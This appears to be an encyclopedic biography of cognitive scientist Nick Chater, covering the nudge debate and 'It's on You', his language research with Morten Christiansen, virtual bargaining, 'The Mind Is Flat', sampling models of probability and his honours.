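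Chater and Loewenstein also described companies that encouraged people to see social problems as personal failings. BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint", and nearly 300,000 people completed its calculator in 2004. Packaging and drinks companies funded Keep America Beautiful, whose best-known advertisement carried the message that people start pollution and people can stop it. Meanwhile, industry lobbied against bans on plastic bags, and ten American states stopped their cities from introducing such bans. After San Jose in California banned the bags, the number in its storm drains fell by 89%.

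These examples are strong evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that behavioural scientists helped them get it. Chater and Loewenstein nevertheless included themselves in the criticism, writing that most of their own policy research had focused on individuals and that they had "inadvertently assisted" corporate opponents of reform. They mentioned their consulting and advisory work on heating, insulation, travel and diet.

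### The defence of nudging

Sunstein replied first in August 2022, with *The rhetoric of reaction redux*. He thought that critics of nudging used three standard objections to reform that the economist Albert Hirschman had identified: that it will make the problem worse, have no effect or endanger something valuable. In *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) answered that they wanted the kind of large reform that Hirschman's reactionaries had opposed. They added a fourth strategy, "Blaming the Individual", and wrote that they had not called for an end to nudging.

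In the CHIBE interview *i-Frame, s-Frame, and the Use of Behavioral Economics in Government*, Sunstein said that he admired the two researchers and was "startled" by their paper. His fullest response was his 2023 commentary, *The real world of policymaking*, in which he argued that behavioural scientists in government already spend most of their time changing systems. American fuel-economy rules, for example, pass the government's cost–benefit tests only because of evidence that buyers undervalue future savings on fuel. Officials had also used findings about inertia to enrol more than 10 million poor children in free school meals.

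Sunstein had worked on well over 2,000 regulations and knew of no case in which a nudge had stopped a stronger policy. He thought a nudge was more likely to help bring one about, since it can draw attention to a problem. He dismissed the surveys as irrelevant to how governments make laws, and called the account of corporate influence a "conspiracy theory" that ignored trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

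Chater and Loewenstein replied that other senior policymakers had told them of cases in which the promise of nudges had weakened support for larger reforms. They also quoted a 2021 article in which Sunstein himself contrasted automatic enrolment in green energy with the older view that a tax was the best approach. They added that economists and political scientists of every persuasion assume that powerful groups defend their interests. They did not claim that crowding out was a major cause of inaction on climate change.

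Neither side has settled the matter. Sunstein is right that a drop in support for a tax in a survey doesn't show that any government abandoned one. But if a nudge seemed sufficient and so nobody proposed a law, an official would find it hard to notice. The 2019 study suggests that being honest about how little a nudge will achieve removes much of the danger, and both sides could accept that.

Thaler objected on more practical grounds. He told Chater and Loewenstein that American politics was too broken for major reform, which left nudges as one of the few tools available. He also argued that trials understate what behavioural science could do, because researchers can test only what governments allow, often just a change of wording. Chater and Loewenstein answered that the same constraints apply when governments choose policies.

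Michael Hallsworth, a managing director at the Behavioural Insights Team, doubted that the line between the two frames was clear. Chater and Loewenstein replied that a policy's frame depends on whose behaviour is in question. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops is a nudge for smokers, who can still buy them, but a rule for shopkeepers. This answer preserves the definition, but it means that a single policy can belong to both frames, which makes it harder to say how much of behavioural scientists' work has been on the wrong one.

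Many commentators said that governments need both kinds of policy. A 2010 report by the Institute for Government and the Cabinet Office, which informed the team's creation, had already described behavioural science as a complement to conventional policy. Chater and Loewenstein agreed and regretted not having made this clearer. Behavioural research can, for instance, help governments design a carbon tax that the public will accept. They wrote that researchers overselling nudges was less of a danger than policymakers who "overbought" them to avoid harder decisions.

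The Behavioural Insights Team has also moved towards studying systems. In *A Manifesto for Applying Behavioral Science* (2023), the team proposed designing randomised trials that take better account of how the parts of a system interact.

### *It's on You*

Chater and Loewenstein made the argument to general readers in *It's on You*, published on 27 January 2026. According to Publishers Weekly, they had set out to study successful nudges but found one failure after another. They wrote that behavioural researchers had "sleepwalked into the enemy's ranks" and described nudges of their own that had failed. On the American radio programme Science Friday, Chater also discussed his part in spreading the idea of individual responsibility.

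The British publisher of *It's on You* calls Chater and Loewenstein "two original proponents of the nudge principle". The description fits Loewenstein better, because he co-wrote one of the two papers that launched the approach in 2003. Chater is better documented as an adviser and consultant.

The publishers' summary, that nudges "rarely work", is harsher than the 2023 paper, in which the average effect was small but positive. The difference depends partly on what counts as working. The book counts automatic enrolment in pensions and organ donation as failures, on the grounds that neither has been shown to increase total savings or donations. Automatic enrolment can still get more people into pension plans even if it does not increase total savings.

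In the lines the publisher chose to quote, reviewers in the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic* and the *Financial Times* found much of the argument of *It's on You* persuasive. The *New York Review of Books* was more guarded, calling it "in some ways a powerful and coruscating book" with clear and lively chapters of evidence.

Loewenstein told Bittel that most people who had contacted the two men about the earlier paper supported it, and that other academics had cited it well over 800 times. He thought he could see its influence in what some long-standing advocates of nudging now recommended, but said this might be wishful thinking. Sunstein was still defending nudges in November 2026, when he praised researchers and governments around the world for work he said was "saving both lives and money".

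## Language research, The Mind Is Flat and the Rumelhart Prize

Chater's main collaborator on language is Morten Christiansen, a psychologist at Cornell University. Their first joint papers came out in 1992, while Chater was lecturing at Edinburgh. Christiansen took his doctorate at Edinburgh. Academic Tree's *Morten H. Christiansen* page, which accepts entries from users, names Chater as his doctoral mentor but places the doctorate at University College London, to which Chater did not return until 2005.

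Their early work together was connectionist. In 1999 they published a neural-network model of sentences nested inside other sentences, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Most people lose track of this sentence, although it follows the rules of English. Linguists usually explained this by saying that the grammar in a speaker's head allows unlimited nesting but a separate memory limit gets in the way. Christiansen and Chater trained networks to predict the next word in small artificial languages with nested sentences. The networks coped with shallow nesting and did worse as it got deeper, much as people do, although nobody had given them an unlimited grammar or a separate memory limit.

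### Languages adapted to the brain

Children learn their first language quickly from limited evidence, so they must be good at guessing how it works. Noam Chomsky proposed that this is because they are born with a Universal Grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages. Some of these principles look arbitrary. In "John said he won", "he" can refer to John, but in "He said John won" it cannot, and a language with a different rule would seem to work just as well.

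Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, asked how such principles could have got into human genes. The best-known answer came from Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, who compared the principles to modem settings, where the choice hardly matters as long as both computers use the same ones. They argued that once a community had settled on an arbitrary rule, people whose genes made it easier to learn would communicate better and leave more children.

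Christiansen and Chater thought the modem comparison worked against Pinker and Bloom. Modems share settings because engineers agree on standards and enforce them, and without that effort the settings would soon diverge. Early humans lived in scattered groups with nobody enforcing a standard. If each group's genes had adapted to its own language, different populations should now have different innate grammars, but children of any ancestry learn whatever language they grow up with.

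Languages also change much faster than genes. English speakers today cannot read the English of a thousand years ago without training. A gene that helped with one arbitrary linguistic rule would therefore lose its advantage long before it could spread. Christiansen and Chater called language a "moving target" for natural selection. In 2009 they and Florencia Reali tested the idea with computer simulations in which genes and language could both change. Genes for particular linguistic features spread when the language was stable but not when it changed quickly.

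Other linguists thought that Universal Grammar had appeared through a few lucky mutations, without gradual adaptation. Christiansen and Chater rejected this too, and concluded that languages had adapted to brains rather than brains to language. Forms that are easier to learn are more likely to survive from one generation to the next. Children guess right about their language because earlier children, with similar brains, made similar guesses.

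Word order is an example of how this could work. English speakers tend to move a long phrase to the end of a sentence, as in "She left on the table the letter she had been looking for all week", while Japanese speakers prefer to put long phrases first. The verb comes early in an English clause and late in a Japanese one, so both habits keep related words close together. This reduces the load on memory, so neither habit requires an innate rule about long phrases.

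The argument is strongest against arbitrary rules. Christiansen and Chater accepted that a useful and permanent feature of language, such as the ability to build endless messages from a limited stock of words, might be expected to become genetically encoded. They still had to explain the patterns that all languages seem to share. Endress and Katzir (2016), in *Linguistics, cognitive psychology, and the Now-or-Never bottleneck*, complained that the 2008 paper ignored the strongest of these. For instance, someone may know that Kim ate peas and something else yesterday, but no known language allows the question "What did Kim eat peas and yesterday?" Showing that an innate grammar could not have evolved does not explain why, so Christiansen and Chater would need an account based on meaning, memory or some other general feature of thought.

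### Learning what not to say

Without an innate grammar, it is also harder to explain how children learn which sentences are ungrammatical, since adults seldom tell them. A child hears "The rabbit disappeared" but never "He disappeared the rabbit". That alone doesn't show that the second sentence is ungrammatical, because the child has never heard many grammatical sentences either.

Chater worked on this problem with Anne Hsu and Paul Vitányi, using the simplicity principle. A grammar with an extra restriction takes longer to state, but it shortens the description of what the child hears because it leaves fewer possibilities open. Suppose a child's grammar lets "disappear" appear equally often with and without an object. Recording which pattern occurred then takes one bit each time the child hears the verb. A grammar that allows only the pattern without an object, as in "The rabbit disappeared",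 saves that bit. If stating the restriction takes 20 bits, the stricter grammar gives the shorter total description once the child has heard the verb more than 20 times.

The method turns a dispute about whether children could learn a rule into an estimate of how many examples they would need. Rules about common words should be easy to learn, while rules about very rare ones may need more examples than a child ever hears. The estimates depend on how the researcher writes the grammar down, a difficulty Chater and Vitányi had acknowledged for the simplicity principle in general.

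### The Now-or-Never bottleneck

In *The Now-or-Never bottleneck*, Christiansen and Chater (2015) proposed that languages adapt to a particular feature of the brain, the short life of sensory memory. The paper appeared in print in 2016 with commentaries from other researchers.

People normally speak at about 10 to 15 phonemes (distinct speech sounds) per second, or roughly 150 words a minute. The raw memory of a sound lasts only about a tenth of a second before new sounds overwrite it, and people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. At 12 phonemes a second, four phonemes last a third of a second, which is often less than one word.

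Listeners get around this by compressing what they hear into larger units, or chunks. Four words cover about 1.6 seconds of speech, and four phrases of three words each cover almost five. In a 1980 experiment, a student who practised for more than 200 hours increased the number of random digits he could repeat from 7 to 79, largely by treating chunks of digits as running times. His memory for letters stayed at about six, so he had learned to compress digits without enlarging his memory.

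Christiansen and Chater called their account of listening "Chunk-and-Pass". The listener groups sounds into words as they arrive, passes the words on to be grouped into phrases, and does the same at each higher level until only the gist remains. The listener must do this immediately because the details are soon lost. Speaking reverses the process, starting with a general message and filling in the words and sounds just before they are needed. In conversation, the gap between speakers is typically about 200 milliseconds, but preparing even one word takes about 600, so people have to start planning a reply before the other person has finished.

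Christiansen and Chater drew three conclusions from these limits. Words that belong together should usually be close together, because a listener has to complete one chunk before losing it. Learning a language should be more like learning a skill than working out a theory of its grammar. Languages should change one construction at a time, as people learn and reuse particular chunks.

Chater and Christiansen (2016) described most commentators as generally supportive in their reply, *Squeezing through the Now-or-Never bottleneck*. In *Linguistic structure emerges through the interaction of memory constraints and communicative pressures*, Lewis and Frank (2016) agreed that memory matters but pointed out that it cannot be the only influence, because the language easiest to compress would have a single word and be useless for communication. Speakers also need listeners to understand them, which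 may be why less predictable words tend to be longer. The zoologist Arnon Lotem and colleagues objected to treating the memory limit as fixed. People vary in how much they can remember, and some of that variation is inherited, so the limit could itself have evolved, perhaps because forgetting helps learners discard accidental patterns.

Endress and Katzir were much more critical. They argued that models which learn to predict speech, without any explicit grammar, cannot explain why people recognise "Evil unicorns devour xylophones" as grammatical, since nobody could have predicted those words from experience. Chater and Christiansen replied by citing work that Reali, Christiansen and a colleague had published in 2005. People who had learned an artificial language from examples could recognise new sequences as correct even when they contained pairs of neighbouring words that had never occurred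 together in training. A simple neural network could also process such sequences. A learner who has found that "unicorns" behaves like "rabbits" and "devour" like "eat" can accept "unicorns devour" without having heard the two words together.

That answers the point about unicorns well, but Endress and Katzir made a more damaging one. Several standard methods for analysing sentences process words one at a time without going back to the original sounds, yet still use explicit grammatical rules. The bottleneck is compatible with these methods as well as with Chunk-and-Pass, so it cannot show that people do without such rules. There is also evidence that listeners keep fairly fine details of sounds over the length of an utterance, which suggests that the "never" in "Now-or-Never" is too strong.

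Christiansen and Chater brought their research together in an academic book, *Creating Language* (2016), and wrote *The Language Game* (2022) for general readers. The later book compares language to charades. Players improvise gestures to get a message across, reuse the ones that work and gradually simplify them until they share conventions that nobody designed.

### Virtual bargaining

Since 2014, Chater has developed the theory of virtual bargaining with Jennifer Misyak, Tigran Melkonyan and Hossam Zeitoun. The theory is that people coordinate by doing what they would have agreed to do if they had been able to discuss it. Charades works only if both players interpret a gesture the same way, and Chater uses the theory to explain how they do so.

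Misyak, Takao Noguchi and Chater found in experiments that pairs of players could reverse the meaning of a signal from one round of a game to the next, without any discussion. In games of the kind they used, three closed boxes each contain either bananas or a scorpion. One player knows what is in each box and can mark one of them. The other player has to decide which boxes to open. They cannot talk, but both know how many boxes contain bananas. If only one does, the first player should mark it, and the marker means "open this". If two do, it is better to mark the scorpion, so that the marker means "avoid this" and the second player can safely open the other two.

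Standard game theory has trouble here because it assumes that each player chooses the best response to what the other is likely to do. The first player's best choice depends on how the second will read the marker, which depends on what the second expects the first to mean by it. "Mark the bananas" and "mark the scorpion" are both stable conventions if both players follow them. In virtual bargaining, the players follow the convention they would have chosen together. With two boxes of bananas, they would choose to mark the scorpion because it gets them more food.

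The Cognitive Science Society traces the idea to earlier work by Herbert Clark, David Lewis, Thomas Schelling and Paul Grice on conventions, coordination and meaning. In Chater's version, people form these unspoken agreements on the spot, and each one sets a precedent for the next. He and his colleagues have also applied the theory to moral judgement, teamwork and the question of whether competing companies can collude without communicating.

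The boxes are an easy case because both players want the same thing. When people's interests conflict, the agreement they would have reached depends on how much each wants a deal and what each could do if there were none. The theory then also needs an account of how people bargain, and it is only as precise as that account.

### *The Mind Is Flat*

Chater's *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) extends the idea of improvisation guided by precedent to individual minds. He argues that the brain makes up thoughts and reasons as it needs them, using fragments of past experience, and does it so quickly that people think they are looking them up. In his view, people have no store of beliefs, motives and preferences, hidden or otherwise, for introspection or therapy to bring to the surface, though they usually assume they do.

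His evidence includes research on "choice blindness" by the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall. In their best-known experiment, published in 2005, they showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

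If people report their reasons by looking inward, it is hard to see how they could give reasons for a choice they didn't make. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people invent at least some of their explanations. But it is much weaker evidence for the larger claim that they have no stable preferences. The participants chose between two strangers' faces, often with little at stake, and may not have had much of a preference. Someone who has voted for the same party for 40 years, or who has always hated olives, seems more likely to have a stable one.

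Chater explains such cases by precedent. People repeat and adapt what they have thought and done before, so they can behave consistently without consulting a fixed set of beliefs. This may be right, but it makes the disagreement harder to test. If someone's memories lead to the same answer every time a question comes up, there is little practical difference between saying that they keep inventing the answer and saying that they believe it.

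The book also seems to conflict with Chater's earlier work with Oaksford, which explained reasoning as revising beliefs according to the rules of probability, since a person with no stored beliefs would seem to have nothing to revise. His research with Adam Sanborn and Jian-Qiao Zhu at Warwick may partly reconcile the two. They proposed that the brain approximates probabilities by bringing a few examples to mind, rather than by storing or calculating the probabilities.

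In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by thinking of N cases, of which S are examples of it. Because a handful of cases can easily mislead, the person moves the estimate from S/N towards one half. In a simple version, the estimate is (S + 1) / (N + 2), which is the correct Bayesian answer for someone who began by treating every possible probability as equally likely. If all five of five cases are examples of the event, the estimate is 6/7, or about 86%, rather than 100%.

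This correction is sensible for each question alone, but it can make a set of answers incoherent. Suppose three candidates have equal chances of winning an election, and a person considers each candidate separately, bringing five cases to mind each time. On average, 5/3 of the cases will favour that candidate, so the average estimate is (5/3 + 1) / 7, or 38%. The three estimates add up to 114%. People's estimates for several alternatives do often add up to more than 100%, which psychologists had usually treated as a plain error.

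Sampling lets Chater keep Bayesian reasoning without assuming that the mind stores ready-made probabilities. The mind must still store something from which to draw examples. The claim that the mind is flat then becomes a claim that it stores traces of past experience rather than finished beliefs. Two papers in a later journal issue in Chater's honour discuss the flat-mind hypothesis and whether it is compatible with human rationality.

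### Papers on artificial intelligence

Chater edited the book *Human-Like Machine Intelligence* (2022) with the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton. He later co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi et al., 2024) with ten others, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. The researchers described wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that are too uncertain or poorly defined to solve by analysis. Some are rules of thumb for the problem itself. Others are metacognitive, meaning they concern one's own thinking, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge or considering other people's points of view. The researchers argued that AI systems were particularly weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make them more reliable in new situations, easier to understand and safer.

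"Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation" (2025), a paper with many authors led by the philosopher and psychologist Brian Earp, starts from the fact that people expect different things of a teacher, a friend and an employee. An employer may give an employee orders, for example, but not the other way round. The paper proposes that designers and regulators consider which of these expectations should apply when an AI system acts as a tutor, therapist or romantic partner. Some may not apply, because an AI system does not get tired and, in the authors' view, lacks conscious experience.

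### Honours since 2010

The Cognitive Science Society elected Chater a fellow in 2010, and the British Academy did so in 2012. He has been an associate editor of *Cognitive Science*, *Psychological Review* and *Psychological Science*. In 2019 *The Mind Is Flat* won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers for the best book in clinical psychology.

His most important honour is the 2023 David E. Rumelhart Prize, which the Cognitive Science Society awards each year for contributions to the theory of human cognition. It comes with $100,000 and a bronze medal. The prize is named after David Rumelhart, who helped to develop back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Chater had co-written a short article for the prize's tenth anniversary in 2010.

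The award citation lists his Bayesian account of reasoning, the simplicity principle, the comparative nature of judgement, his two papers with Christiansen on language and brain, and virtual bargaining. It also credits him with improving public understanding of science and applying behavioural research to business and government. The award came before *It's on You*, his book criticising much of this applied work.

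Christiansen and Oaksford edited an issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science* to mark the prize. According to Warwick Business School, Christiansen called Chater "a true cognitive scientist" whose work ranges over psychology, philosophy, computer modelling, language and parts of economics. In the issue's final paper, "Hunting for Paradoxes" (2025), Chater recommends that cognitive scientists look for paradoxes about how the mind works and then try to solve them.
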